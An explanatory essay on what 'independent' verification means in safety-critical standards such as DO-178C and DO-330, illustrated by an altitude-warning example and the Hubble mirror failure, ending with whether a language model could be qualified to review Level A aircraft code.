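# Independent verification in safety-critical standards, and whether an AI system can provide it

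## What makes a check independent

Independent verification means that someone other than the author checks a piece of work before anyone relies on it. Regulators and customers demand it where a mistake could kill people or ruin a firm, such as in flight software, banks' risk models, and the controls on nuclear weapons and large payments. The word "independent" can refer to several requirements that are easily confused: the checker may have to be a different person, belong to a different organisation, have the freedom and power to object, or give their agreement before anything happens. It has recently become less clear whether the checker has to be a person, because language models can now both write and review software.

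In this section, "author" means whoever or whatever produced the item, and "checker" means whoever or whatever examines it. Either may be a person, a team, a tool or an AI system.

### When authors check their own work

Suppose an aircraft's warning system has one requirement, meaning a written rule for what a product must do: the warning is on when the aircraft is above 10,000 feet, and off otherwise. The programmer reads "above" as "at or above" and writes code that turns the warning on at 10,000 feet and higher. She then writes a careful test that checks 9,999, 10,000 and 10,001 feet, and she writes down beforehand what the program should do at each altitude.

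| Altitude (feet) | Requirement | Program | Her test expects | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9,999 | off | off | off | pass |
| 10,000 | off | on | on | pass |
| 10,001 | on | on | on | pass |

A programmer's code is wrong at 10,000 feet, but her test at that altitude passes because she based both the code and the expected answer on the same reading of the requirement. The pass shows only that she was consistent. Running the test again or adding more altitudes would not reveal the error.

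*The Art of Software Testing* (Myers, 2012) says that one reason programmers should avoid testing their own programs is that someone who has misunderstood the problem will probably carry the same misunderstanding into the tests. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) expresses this in symbols. Let S be the written specification and Ŝ the author's interpretation of it. The author derives both the program P and the tests T from Ŝ, so if Ŝ differs from S, P and T can agree with each other perfectly while both disagree with S. Sion and April are writing about AI coding agents, but the argument applies to any author, even one who works carefully and in good faith.

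Now suppose she reads the requirement correctly but tests only 5,000 and 15,000 feet. The tests pass whether or not the code is right at the boundary. Even if it is right, a colleague could later change "greater than" to "greater than or equal to", and every test would still pass. She cannot easily find this gap herself because, as Sion and April observe, the author chooses what to test with the same attention that missed it in the first place. Myers adds that testers naturally concentrate on valid and expected inputs. It takes a different frame of mind to ask what the program does when the altimeter sends nothing, or to notice that a payroll program that pays every employee correctly is still faulty if it also prints cheques for people who do not exist.

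Exhaustive testing can be impractical even for a small program. Myers describes one with about 100 trillion distinct paths from start to finish. At one test every five minutes, covering them all would take roughly a billion years. Someone therefore has to choose which cases to test, and any cases that person overlooks stay untested.

Programmers also want to see their work pass. Had the programmer not written down her expected answers, she might have run the program at 10,000 feet, seen the warning come on, and thought that it looked about right. Myers calls this "the eye seeing what it wants to see", and recommends writing down the expected output before running the test. This helps prevent wishful reading but does nothing against misreading, since the programmer in the table still wrote down the wrong answer in advance. Myers thinks that organisations share this reluctance to find fault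 with their own work, and would rather that a company did not test its own programs either. He does accept that once somebody has found a fault, the original programmer is usually the most efficient person to track down its cause.

Perkin-Elmer, the contractor that made the Hubble Space Telescope's 2.4-metre main mirror, shaped it in cycles. Workers reflected light from the surface to measure its shape, polished away the errors, and measured again. They measured through a reflective null corrector, an optical device that served as the template for the shape they wanted. According to NASA's *Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (1990), a lens in that device was 1.3 millimetres out of place. The workers polished the mirror to match the faulty template, then used the same template to verify the result. The finished mirror was wrong by ten times the permitted tolerance, and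 the project team learned of the error only after the telescope's launch in April 1990.

Two other instruments at the company had revealed the error. One, used to align the apparatus, imitated the reflection from a perfect mirror; the other, built only from lenses, measured the curvature at the mirror's centre. Both readings disagreed with the template, but staff attributed the discrepancies to flaws in those instruments. NASA's investigators also report that great concern about cost and schedule discouraged people from considering independent tests. They acknowledge that they are judging with hindsight, but other telescope programmes had already suffered similar errors, and people on the project had considered and rejected some simple tests for a gross mistake.

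### What a check compares with what

The altitude test and the final measurement of the mirror were both attempts at verification, which means checking that an item meets its requirements. Validation means checking that the requirements themselves suit the intended use. If pilots need the warning from 8,000 feet, a program that follows the 10,000-foot rule exactly passes verification but should fail validation. NASA's *SWE-141*, a page of the agency's software engineering handbook, describes verification as checking whether the team is building the system correctly, and validation as checking whether it is building the right system. *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software* (1993), a National Academies report on how NASA checked the Space Shuttle's programs, defines the two separately but remarks that practitioners treat them as a single activity.

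A checker who only compares the program with the requirement will miss any mistake in the requirement, even if the checker is independent of the programmer. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, make this point about DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software. The software's requirements come from a separate process, and if they are bad, a developer who follows the standard faithfully may implement bad requirements correctly.

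DO-178C is an assurance standard, a published document that sets out the evidence a developer must produce before a regulator or customer will accept a product. "Assurance" here means justified confidence that the product has some property, such as safety. Holloway and Graydon searched DO-178C and its supporting papers for explanations of why each piece of evidence justifies confidence, and often found none. The committee members who wrote the standard broadly agreed that nearly all of its objectives were necessary, but agreed much less about why. So when a standard calls for "independence", readers may have to work out for themselves what it is meant to prevent.

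### Independent of whom, in what respect, against what

The National Academies committee called independence the "most misunderstood" feature of this kind of checking. The confusion arises partly because the word "independent" is incomplete on its own. Anyone who claims that a check was independent needs to specify whom it was independent of, in what respect, and which danger that independence was meant to guard against.

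A checker needs to be independent of the author's tools, notes and tests as well as of the author. The Hubble mirror would have been no better if a stranger had made the final measurement with the same null corrector. The committee therefore wanted checkers to have their own test and analysis tools. Two teams will often depend on the same compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions. Where such sharing is unavoidable, the committee asked the checkers to test the shared tool separately, so that a flaw in it does not hide flaws in the software.

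A checker can also lose independence by watching the work being done. The Department of Energy's *Guide to Good Practices for Independent Verification* (1998) is a manual for staff who confirm that a valve or switch at one of the department's facilities is in the right position. It treats a checker as independent if seeing or taking part in the original action has not influenced them. If an operator misreads a label, a colleague standing alongside may make the same mistake. The guide therefore recommends separating the two people by time and distance, so that the checker comes along later and reads the procedure and the label personally. But some steps, such as setting a throttle valve, may need a second person to watch while they happen. The facility then accepts some influence to have a chance to stop a mistake before it does harm. A software reviewer can be influenced in the same way by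 opening the programmer's test before reading the requirement, because the test shows the result the programmer expected, such as a warning being "on" at 10,000 feet.

NASA distinguishes three kinds of independence. Roughly, technical independence depends on who forms the checker's understanding of the problem, managerial independence on who gives the checker orders, and financial independence on who controls the money. A checker can have one kind without another. For example, a colleague at the next desk may interpret the requirement afresh but still answer to the programmer's manager, and an outside consultant with a protected budget may base the whole review on the programmer's own analysis.

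Which of these matters depends on the danger, and there are three that standards try to guard against: honest error, pressure and malice.

The programmer who misread "above" made an honest error. A colleague at the next desk could help catch it by working out what the requirement means without relying on the programmer's interpretation.

Suppose that the colleague does notice the fault, on the day before delivery, and their shared manager badly wants to deliver. The problem is now pressure rather than misreading. The National Academies committee warned that checkers inside the developer's own company face peer pressure that may affect how promptly they report what they find. It thought that checkers who work alongside the developers, sharing their checklists and attending their meetings, also risk unknowingly approving the group's bad decisions. A separate manager and a separate budget are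 remedies for pressure, but they don't help anyone read the word "above" correctly.

A malicious programmer who wants the warning to fail knows what "above" means and will hide the fault where a second reader is unlikely to look. She may also alter the program after the review, or forge the review. A fresh reviewer gives little protection against this unless nobody can install the program without the reviewer's consent. Even that control fails if the programmer and reviewer collude. The reviewer must also understand what they are approving well enough to recognise when it is wrong, so a defence against malice has to include some of the defence against error.

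### Separation and failure independence

A standard can make a check independent only by requiring some form of separation between the author and the checker. They can be different people, belong to different organisations, work from different information or, if they are AI systems, be different models. An auditor can confirm the separation from the names and dates in review records, from organisation charts, and from contracts that show who pays whom. Someone in the aviation industry once asked what "independence" meant in one objective of a standard for software tools. EUROCAE, the European body that publishes such standards, passed on the answer that, for the most demanding grades of tool, the people who write the test cases for that objective should not be the people who developed the tool. An auditor can check this by comparing two lists of names.

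A second check, though, is meant to catch what the author missed. That depends on a different, statistical property called failure independence, which means that the chance of a checker missing a fault does not depend on whether the author or another checker missed it. Two checkers who each miss one fault in ten would together miss one in a hundred if their misses were unrelated, but one in ten if they always missed the same faults.

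An organisation chart can't show whether failures are independent in this sense. A second engineer might work at another company in another country, with her own tools, manager and budget, but she still reads the same English sentence stating the altitude requirement. If it is easy to misread "above" as "at or above", she may well make the same mistake as the first engineer, and her test will then pass the faulty program. This is a common-cause failure, in which two parts or checkers fail together for one shared reason, here an easily misread requirement.

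Software is especially prone to shared failures. A second pump of the same make gives real protection because the two wear out at different times, but two copies of the same program, given the same input, fail at the same moment. Sion and April cite an experiment by the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which even independently developed programs failed in correlated ways.

An assessor applying a standard can inspect whether two checkers are separate, but can usually only hope that they fail independently. Measuring how often both miss the same fault requires knowing which faults they both missed, and on a real project those are the faults nobody has found. Holloway and Graydon report that the official papers supporting DO-178C assert only the "potential efficacy" of its independence requirements, which seems to me as strong a claim as the evidence supports.

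 Put more plainly, the claim is that independence may work, and the papers go no further than that.

Air Force representatives told the National Academies committee that independent teams on their projects had found errors that would otherwise have been missed. The Air Force pays for such teams, and the testimony includes no count of the errors, but it is believable that a second team catches something. The testimony does not show how much both teams miss.

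The Hubble mirror shows that a check can also have very little separation from the work it checks and still not share its fault. The instruments that revealed the mirror's error belonged to the same company as the faulty template and stood in the same plant. The mirror still flew, because the people who saw the readings explained them away and the people qualified to analyse them did not do so in enough detail. NASA was a separate organisation with its own reviewers, but it accepted a plan that relied on one device and never learned of the conflicting readings.

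## Separating author and verifier in aviation software

RTCA, an American standards body, published DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*, in December 2011. EUROCAE issues the same text in Europe as ED-12C. The series began in 1982. According to Holloway and Graydon, the 1992 edition, DO-178B, expanded the scale that grades software by the worst effect its misbehaviour could have on an aircraft, and added tables of what a developer must show at each grade. A joint committee worked on the current edition from 2005 to 2011, updating DO-178B without rewriting it.

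Developers do not have to use DO-178C. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, recognises it in advisory circular AC 20-115D, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). The circular describes an acceptable way to comply with the airworthiness regulations, "but not the only means". A developer who chooses this route must follow it in all applicable respects. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a matching document, *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, and the FAA says that the two agree as far as practicable. In practice, developers have less choice than the circular suggests. An earlier paper from Holloway and Graydon's project describes compliance with DO-178B as the primary route to approval for about two decades.

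DO-178C sets out objectives, activities that would satisfy them, and the evidence a developer should produce. Developers may use other activities if the regulator approves, but they must still meet the objectives. Any requirement for independence is part of the objective. A developer could replace a review meeting with another kind of analysis, but if the objective includes the words "with independence", the author still can't do the analysis alone.

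### How software gets its level

Safety engineers, rather than the people who write the software, determine its level in a separate process. They classify the ways a function could fail by how badly each would affect the aircraft. For the altitude warning, they would ask what could happen if it stayed off when it should be on, or came on when it should be off. The most severe outcome determines the level. Levels range from A, for a catastrophic failure, to E, for a failure with no effect on safety, and level E software has no objectives to meet.

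The level depends on the installation as well as the program. If a company wants to reuse Level C software in another aircraft that needs Level B, the FAA expects the company to upgrade the development record first. That could mean repeating checks that the original authors made themselves.

Holloway and Graydon point out that if safety engineers wrongly assign Level D to software that could cause a catastrophe, its developers are more likely to introduce critical errors and miss them. The misclassification also removes most of the requirements for a separate checker, through no fault of the software team.

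### One word with two definitions

DO-178C defines independence as a separation of responsibilities that ensures objective evaluation. RTCA sells the document, so free accounts of the detail often come from companies that sell their own products. *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification*, one such paper by the software-testing tool maker LDRA, describes the definition as having one part for verification and another for quality assurance.

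Someone other than an item's developer must verify it, though a tool may sometimes do an equivalent job. For quality assurance, the checker must also have the authority to ensure corrective action.

Quality assurance staff look mainly at the process. They check whether the team followed its approved plans, and they review the finished package for conformity. If they discover that programmers have been skipping reviews to save time, they need the authority to make the programmers go back and do them, because otherwise they could only complain. The second definition therefore offers some protection against pressure, while the first deals with honest error.

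The definition of verification gives no comparable power to an engineer who reviews the altitude program and finds the fault. Her finding should still stay on record, because even at Level D the developer must keep a system for reporting and tracking problems. But her role as independent reviewer doesn't give her the authority to hold up delivery.

The definition applies to one item at a time, so two programmers may review each other's modules. A company can comply without a permanent group of verifiers, although LDRA recommends a separate verification team.

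### Which objectives need a second person

*DO-178C Guidance*, from Rapita Systems, another company that serves this market, lists how many objectives there are at each level and how many of them need independence. The last column below is Rapita's independence count minus three.

| Level | Worst failure | Objectives | With independence, by Rapita's count | Rapita's count less three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
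| A | catastrophic | 71 | 33 | 30 |
| B | hazardous | 69 | 21 | 18 |
| C | major | 62 | 8 | 5 |
| D | minor | 26 | 5 | 2 |

The lower figures are probably right. In Holloway and Graydon's analysis, independence in verification first appears at Level B, and Level D has only two quality assurance objectives. Rapita may have reached five by also counting DO-178C's three objectives for dealing with the certification authority, which stay the same from Level D to Level A.

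The difference between Levels C and B is better supported. Holloway and Graydon list seven new objectives at Level B and thirteen that gain a requirement for independence, and Rapita's totals rise by the same amounts.

To follow the thirteen, it helps to know how DO-178C divides up the work. System requirements describe what the equipment must do. The software team turns the software's share of them into high-level requirements, then into more detailed low-level requirements, and then into source code. A compiler produces the executable code that runs on the aircraft. Much of verification consists of comparing one of these products with the one it came from. At Level B, someone other than the author must confirm the following:

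| Item | What the separate checker confirms at Level B |
| --- | --- |
| High-level requirements | They comply with the system requirements. They are accurate and consistent. Their algorithms are accurate. |
| Low-level requirements | They comply with the high-level requirements. They are accurate and consistent. Their algorithms are accurate. |
| Source code | It complies with the low-level requirements. |
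| Executable code | It complies with the low-level requirements. |
| Parameter data file | The file is correct and complete. Its verification has taken place. |
| Tests | They run every statement. They produce every outcome of each decision. They exercise the connections between components. |

A parameter data file holds settings separately from the program. The 10,000-foot threshold could be one of them.

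Twelve of these thirteen objectives already apply at Level C, but the author may do the checking at that level. The thirteenth, which requires testing every outcome of each decision, is new at Level B.

The three objectives for tests concern coverage, or how much of the program the tests exercise. Someone who measures coverage independently can still miss a weak test. If a programmer tests the altitude warning only at 5,000 and 15,000 feet, every statement runs and the decision comes out both ways. A second person will also find that coverage is complete, even though nobody has tested the warning at 10,000 feet.

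Level A adds only two objectives, but it requires independence for twelve more. One concerns robustness, or whether the executable code handles abnormal inputs as the low-level requirements specify. Another concerns additional code, which the compiler generates beyond what the programmer wrote. LDRA remarks that such code gets independent verification anyway, presumably because a tool wrote it, so any engineer who examines it is not its author. The other Level A requirements extend the Level B pattern to more properties of the software and its tests.

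### Who may write which test

The committee also produced DO-248C, a companion volume with 84 frequently asked questions, 21 discussion papers and a brief rationale. The FAA treats it as a supporting document that clarifies DO-178C. Discussion paper 19, which LDRA summarises, is about independence.

According to that summary, the checker can work for the same company and report to the same manager as the author, so a colleague at the next desk qualifies. This is a much weaker requirement than the organisational separation that NASA describes, and it leaves the checker under the same deadline as the author.

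For parameter data, one person creates the file, another verifies it, and a third, independent reviewer checks that the verification was sound. In LDRA's summary, this is the only verification that is explicitly checked by a separate person.

According to the paper, the person who wrote the source code may write the tests that compare the program with its high-level requirements, but not the tests that compare it with its low-level requirements. LDRA's explanation is that developing high-level requirements is generally more collaborative.

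The reasoning seems to be that several people discuss a high-level requirement before anyone writes code for it, so a programmer who misunderstands it has a fair chance of being corrected. A low-level requirement may pass between only a couple of people, and if the programmer misreads it and also writes the test, nobody corrects the mistake. This is a plausible description of how teams work, but LDRA cites no evidence for it, and discussion can also spread a misreading to the whole group.

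Suppose the programmer who reads "above 10,000 feet" as including 10,000 feet writes both the low-level requirements and the code on a Level B project. She writes a low-level requirement for the warning to come on at 10,000 feet or higher, and her code implements it. Her colleagues do the checks that require independence, but she writes the high-level test herself, as the discussion paper permits.

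| Check | Who makes it | What they compare | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Review of low-level requirement | colleague | "10,000 or higher" with "above 10,000" | can reveal the error |
| Review of source code | colleague | code with "10,000 or higher" | match |
| Low-level test | colleague | program with "10,000 or higher" | pass |
| High-level test | programmer | program with her reading of "above 10,000" | pass |
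| Coverage measurement | colleague | tests with code | complete |

Four of the five checks pass, and three of those involve somebody else. The review of the low-level requirement is the only check in which another person compares her interpretation with the original wording. If that colleague is tired, or also reads "above" loosely, the fault goes undetected. Whoever reviewed the high-level requirement for ambiguity might have asked for clearer wording, but the wording was already correct. Having a colleague write the high-level test would add another independent reading of the original sentence, but would take one more person's time. The discussion paper allows this but does not require it.

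The distinction also affects how developers measure coverage. In Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*, Romanski says that some companies measure coverage while running high-level tests, which may cover half the code before detailed testing begins. He thinks regulators' representatives should reject this, because low-level requirements describe the software's intended behaviour and the tests for them check its boundary values. Another reason to reject it is that the programmer may have written the high-level tests herself, so half of her code could count as covered without anyone else having written a test for it.

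### What an auditor can see

Developers show compliance mostly through documents. They start by writing plans, including those for development, verification and quality assurance, and a Plan for Software Aspects of Certification, which sets out how they intend to comply. LDRA advises developers to show in the development plan how they will separate development from verification. As work proceeds, they record who reviewed or tested each item. Jama Software's *What Is DO-178C?*, a guide by a vendor of requirements software, also says the team must document the separation between author and reviewer.

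The developer submits some of this material to the FAA and must make the rest available on request. The authority may also audit the project while it is under way, in what the industry calls Stage of Involvement (SOI) audits. The first comes at the planning milestone, according to a handbook from Rapita Systems. If the verification plan has programmers writing their own low-level tests, the auditor can object before anyone has written a test.

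The FAA's circular allows for projects where the agency chooses not to be involved in liaison with the developer. The developer can then treat the liaison objectives as satisfied once it has produced the data they call for. It still has to meet the other objectives, including those that need independence, but there may be no government auditor to compare the author's name with the verifier's.

When an auditor does look, she can easily test the separation. She can choose a low-level requirement and ask who wrote it, who reviewed it, who wrote the code and who wrote the test. If the programmer is also listed as the author of the low-level test, the project has failed the objective. For a parameter data file, she can look for a third name. She can also confirm that the reviewer examined the version that will fly, because DO-178C requires developers to label every version unambiguously.

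An auditor can learn much less from the names about how the reviewer worked. A signed record looks the same whether the reviewer interpreted the requirement herself, asked the programmer what "above" meant, or picked up the programmer's interpretation by reading the code first. A record with no findings might mean that the code was good or that the reviewer rushed. An auditor can interview people and repeat a few reviews, which will expose some careless work. But an auditor who repeats the altitude review and also misreads "above" will conclude that the reviewer did a good job.

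Holloway and Graydon raise a related worry about the documents, which supply all the evidence in their reconstruction of DO-178C. Under the standard, these documents should be complete, consistent and unambiguous, among other things, but no objective requires a developer to demonstrate that its high-level or low-level requirements are complete. Holloway and Graydon suggest that assessors differ in how much proof of such qualities they demand, which may help explain why the effort needed for approval reportedly varies.

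Past audits can also count in a developer's favour. The FAA and EASA both let companies keep using their DO-178B processes for new software if, among other conditions, those processes have no known deficiencies, such as ones found in audits or reviews. This is a reasonable way to avoid needless change, but a lack of known deficiencies is weak evidence of failure independence, because a misreading that authors and checkers share does not produce a finding.

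### What the second person is supposed to add

DO-178C seldom gives its reasons, so Holloway and Graydon tried to write down the argument it leaves unstated. They set out each conclusion, the evidence for it and why that evidence should be enough, using the standard's own words where they could. Where a reason was missing, they wrote that meeting the objectives was sufficient rather than guess at one.

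The first step of the main argument is to show that the high-level requirements properly express the system requirements, and the second is to show that the executable code satisfies the high-level requirements. If both are true, the software is correct. It is also acceptably safe, provided that the separate safety process has put everything necessary for safety into the requirements.

A second argument concerns confidence, meaning whether the evidence is good enough to justify believing the first argument. Holloway and Graydon place the Level B independence requirements in this second argument, and they classify every difference between Levels A and B as a matter of confidence. This makes sense because, if a program's author and another engineer would run the same test and get the same result, having the other engineer run it changes how far anyone should trust the result, not how correct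 the program is.

How much more trust a second engineer's check deserves depends on how often both engineers would make the same mistake. Holloway and Graydon assign no numbers to any of the methods in DO-178C because they would have had to guess. In their Level B argument, they repeat DO-248C's claim that independence may work, then list the objectives that require it.

According to LDRA, discussion paper 19 in DO-248C does give a purpose for independence, which is to prevent a single misinterpretation from affecting both the design and its verification. The altitude error is this kind of failure. But "prevent" is too strong, because the definition of independence requires only that the verifier did not write the item she is checking, and she may misread the requirement too.

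The stated purpose also doesn't explain the choice of objectives. A misinterpretation can enter the code at Level C as easily as at Level B, and it can enter a high-level test as easily as a low-level one. Cost could explain the differences between levels, since a second engineer's time is expensive and a less severe failure justifies less of it, but the committee did not settle on a rationale. *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012) lists documenting the rationale for every objective in DO-178B among the committee's terms of reference. Holloway and Graydon report that attempts at a comprehensive rationale led to disagreements, some intense, and that members agreed even less about why an objective belonged to a particular level than about why it existed.

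## When a tool may do the second person's work

DO-178C sometimes allows a tool to do the second person's work. Under its definition of independence, a team may use a tool in verification to achieve "equivalence to the human verification activity". The part of the definition on quality assurance has no such clause, presumably because independence there includes the authority to ensure corrective action, which a tool does not have.

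The clause does not explain what makes a tool equivalent to a person, so developers turn to DO-178C's rules on tool qualification. These rules set out the evidence developers must produce before they can rely on a tool's output without checking it. Holloway and Graydon quote the standard as requiring a tool to provide "confidence at least equivalent" to that of the processes it eliminates, reduces or automates.

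### When a tool needs qualification

Many tools used on an aircraft software project need no qualification. A compiler can introduce a mistake, but the team tests the executable code it produces and may catch the mistake then. A tool needs qualification when it eliminates, shortens or automates a step that DO-178C requires and nobody verifies its output. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) describes this threshold as relying on a tool without full manual verification.

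The same tool may need qualification in one use and not in another. Suppose the colleague who reviews the altitude program uses an editor that highlights the comparisons in the code. The editor needs no qualification if she still reads every line. But if she reads only the highlighted lines, it does need qualification, because she is relying on it to find every comparison.

DO-178C sorts these uses by what could go wrong:

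- **Criterion 1** covers a tool whose output becomes part of the airborne software, so it could insert an error. A program that generates source code from a diagram is an example.
- **Criterion 2** covers a tool that automates one verification step and could miss an error, where the team also uses its results to justify dropping or reducing some other step. For example, a team might use a tool to look for possible divisions by zero, and then leave out the tests for them as well.
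- **Criterion 3** covers a tool that could miss an error but replaces nothing beyond the check it automates. The highlighting editor belongs here.

The criterion and the software level together determine the tool qualification level (TQL). There are five, from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5.

| Software level | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
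| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A tool that only checks gets the lightest qualification level even on Level A software, probably because its failure does harm only if someone has already made an error and no other check catches it. Criterion 2 is stricter at Levels A and B because it applies when the team has removed some of those other checks.

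This reasoning is weaker when one check matters much more than the rest. In the altitude example, only the review of the low-level requirement could have revealed the programmer's misreading. A team could use a criterion 3 tool for that review and qualify the tool only to TQL-5.

### What qualification demands

The detailed rules are in DO-330, *Software Tool Qualification Considerations*, which RTCA published alongside DO-178C. Holloway and Graydon reconstructed its argument as well.

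At TQL-5, the team can qualify a tool without examining its internals. The team identifies the tool, describes its intended use and writes its operational requirements, which state what it must do for its users. After installing the tool where the project will use it, the team verifies that its functions and outputs comply with those requirements and confirms that it meets the needs of the process it serves. The team must also label versions unambiguously, allow only authorised releases, and work out whether any known problem undermines the operational requirements.

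The operational requirement for a simple checker for the altitude program might be that, where a software requirement contains "above N", the tool reports any comparison in the matching code other than "greater than N". A tester gives the tool one program that uses "greater than or equal to" and expects a report, then gives it a correct program and expects none. The operational requirement covers only the wording "above N", so if someone writes "exceeds 10,000 feet" instead, the tool provides no assurance and a person has to make the comparison.

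The higher levels demand more evidence about how the tool works:

| Level | Main additions |
| --- | --- |
| TQL-4 | Operational requirements that are complete, accurate, verifiable and consistent. More detailed tool requirements, with accurate algorithms and defined error conditions. Tests that cover those requirements. |
| TQL-3 | Low-level requirements for the tool, checks of its source code, and tests that run every statement. |
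| TQL-2 | Tests that produce every outcome of each decision. Independence for 16 existing objectives. |
| TQL-1 | Tests showing that each condition within a decision can affect its outcome. Independence for 11 more objectives. |

*Independence Meaning for DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-0 Objective 5* (2024), a paper from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, advises that a tool's developers should not write the test cases for checking the installed tool against its operational requirements. The advice covers TQL-1 and TQL-2. The forum reasoned that the tool itself is being verified. The forum is a joint user group of EUROCAE and RTCA, and its papers are not official guidance.

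But only criterion 1 tools reach TQL-1 or TQL-2, so this separation never applies to a tool that only checks. One engineer could build a checking tool and write its tests, and a Level A project could then use the tool in place of an independent reviewer. If that engineer believes "above 10,000" includes 10,000, both the tool and its tests will contain the mistake.

Even TQL-5 gives some protection against this. The project must confirm that the tool suits its own process, so somebody has a reason to read the operational requirements critically. Independent quality assurance also applies, but it checks whether the team followed its plans, and a team can do that while misreading "above".

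### A generator and a checker with a shared part

Suppose a company sells two tools. One generates source code from low-level requirements, and the other checks source code against those requirements. Qualifying the generator for a Level A project would require TQL-1. The project team can avoid that expense by verifying the generated code, and would like to use the checker for this because a criterion 3 tool needs only TQL-5.

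The generator and the checker contain the same parser, which converts the text of a requirement into a form a program can use. If the parser converts "above" into "at or above", the generator produces the wrong comparison. The checker then compares the code with the same wrong interpretation and finds no discrepancy. The same problem arises when a programmer misreads a requirement and then tests her own code against that misreading.

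If a generator and its checker share a faulty parser, a record that lists one tool as the author and another as the checker would not reveal the problem. The forum's advice would not reveal it either, because it concerns the people who test a single tool. From TQL-4 upwards, DO-330 has an objective on protection mechanisms, particularly for tools with several functions. These mechanisms might stop the generator from corrupting the checker's data, but they do not prevent errors from a faulty parser that both functions use as intended.

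The National Academies committee's advice on shared compilers would help here. The project could test the parser separately against expected results that a person has worked out from the original requirements. An assessor could also ask the vendor which components the two tools share.

A second parser would remove the shared component, but both parsers could still be wrong in the same way if one developer writes both, or if two developers work from the same internal note about what "above" means. Buying the tools from different companies makes this less likely, though both companies could still misread an ambiguous definition.

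Shared parts are harder to identify in language models. Products from different companies may use the same underlying model, and different models may have been trained on much of the same text.

### A language model that reviews Level A code

Suppose a team on a Level A project wants to use a language model to check whether source code complies with its low-level requirements. DO-178C requires independence for this check at Level A. One requirement is that a warning must be on above 10,000 feet, but the programmer has written "greater than or equal to". The model receives the requirement and the code and returns a list of discrepancies.

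The project can't enter the model in the review record as the second person. In its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the FAA tells the industry to treat AI as an algorithm or computer, not as a human, because personifying AI blurs who is responsible for safety. The FAA considers the designer and maintainer of an AI system accountable, rather than the system itself, unless the law assigns the responsibility elsewhere. The project therefore has to treat the model as a tool and either have a person verify its output or qualify it.

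#### If a person checks every output

If the model reports one discrepancy in a 500-line file, an engineer can confirm it within a minute by checking that line against its requirement. But the model's output also implies that the other 499 lines comply, and she can verify that only by comparing them with their requirements, which means doing the whole review herself.

If the reviewer did not write the code and does the whole review herself, she provides the project's independent check. The model may still be worth using because it may find something she missed, but it doesn't save her any work. If she looks only at the discrepancies the model reported, the project is relying on the model wherever it reported nothing. The project then needs to qualify the model, because it has shortened a required step without verifying the tool's output.

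She would also do better to finish her own review before opening the model's report, since a report with no findings could influence her just as the programmer's tests could. In *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, a paper for a September conference of aviation regulators, EASA (2026) warns more generally that people may trust an AI system's outputs too much or too little. EASA does not think that simply placing a human "in the loop" is enough.

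Checking would take less work if the model returned something easier to verify than to produce, such as a mathematical proof that a small, separate program could check.

#### If the project qualifies the model

The criterion depends on how the project uses the model's review. If the review replaces only the human comparison of code with requirements, criterion 3 applies and the model needs TQL-5. If the project also cites the review as a reason to run fewer tests, criterion 2 applies and it needs TQL-4. Many coding assistants also propose corrections, and if a correction goes into the program unverified, criterion 1 applies and the model needs TQL-1.

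The project's first difficulty is writing the operational requirements. The project wants a model that meets the requirement "Report every way in which the code fails to comply with its requirements", but no set of tests could show that a model meets it, because code can fail to comply in endlessly many ways. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes a similar problem with machine learning on board aircraft, where the intended behaviour emerges from training and nobody has written it down as a list of things the system "shall" do.

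A project could narrow the model's task to finding specific kinds of error, such as wrong comparisons at a boundary, mismatched units and missing branches, and then test it on programs with seeded faults, which are errors planted on purpose. That would be a workable operational requirement, but a person would still have to look for every other kind of error, and a conventional tool might handle some of the listed kinds more predictably.

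Another response is to make the requirement statistical. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of missing a boundary error. The probability that it finds all of 300 such errors is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. If a model finds all 300, we can be roughly 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in a hundred. But this holds only if the 300 are like a random sample of the errors programmers make, and if the model's chance of catching one does not depend on whether it catches the others. Three hundred versions of the altitude program would provide an amount of evidence closer to that of one test than of 300.

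A low miss rate is not enough by itself, because the standard requires confidence at least equivalent to that of the process the tool replaces, here a review by a second engineer. DO-178C gives no figure for how often such an engineer misses an error, but a project could also plant errors for its own engineers to find and compare their miss rate with the tool's. That seems the fairest way to test equivalence, though engineers who know about the experiment may read more carefully than usual.

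The next difficulty is repeatability. The old edition of the standard, DO-178B, restricted qualification to deterministic tools, meaning those that produce the same output from the same input in the same environment. That rule would exclude many language models, but none of the DO-330 objectives that Holloway and Graydon set out, from TQL-5 to TQL-1, repeats it. Repeatability still matters because the installed tool's outputs must comply with its operational requirements, and a test is useful evidence of compliance only if the tool will behave the same way afterwards.

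Even under DO-178B, the FAA did not interpret "deterministic" strictly for every tool. Under Order 8110.49, its guidance to staff on software approval, a tool counted as deterministic if every possible variation in its output was correct. This looser reading did not cover tools that affect the final executable code. By this standard, a model could qualify if it described the altitude error differently on each of five runs, but not if it missed the error on one of them.

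The project can reduce the variation by running the model on its own machines and turning off the random choice of words. It can also run the review several times and combine the findings. If each run had a one-in-five chance of missing the error and the misses were unrelated, all five runs would miss it only about three times in 10,000. But all five runs use the same model and text, so if the model consistently treats "above" as including the boundary, repeating the review won't help it find the error.

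A repeatable model can also be wrong on a program that closely resembles one it got right. Bezzecchi and colleagues defend machine learning against the charge of randomness by arguing that a trained model responds consistently to similar inputs. One of their examples is a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes, where similar conditions should usually lead to similar advice. But a code reviewer has to give opposite answers for the correct and faulty versions of the altitude program, which can differ by a single character.

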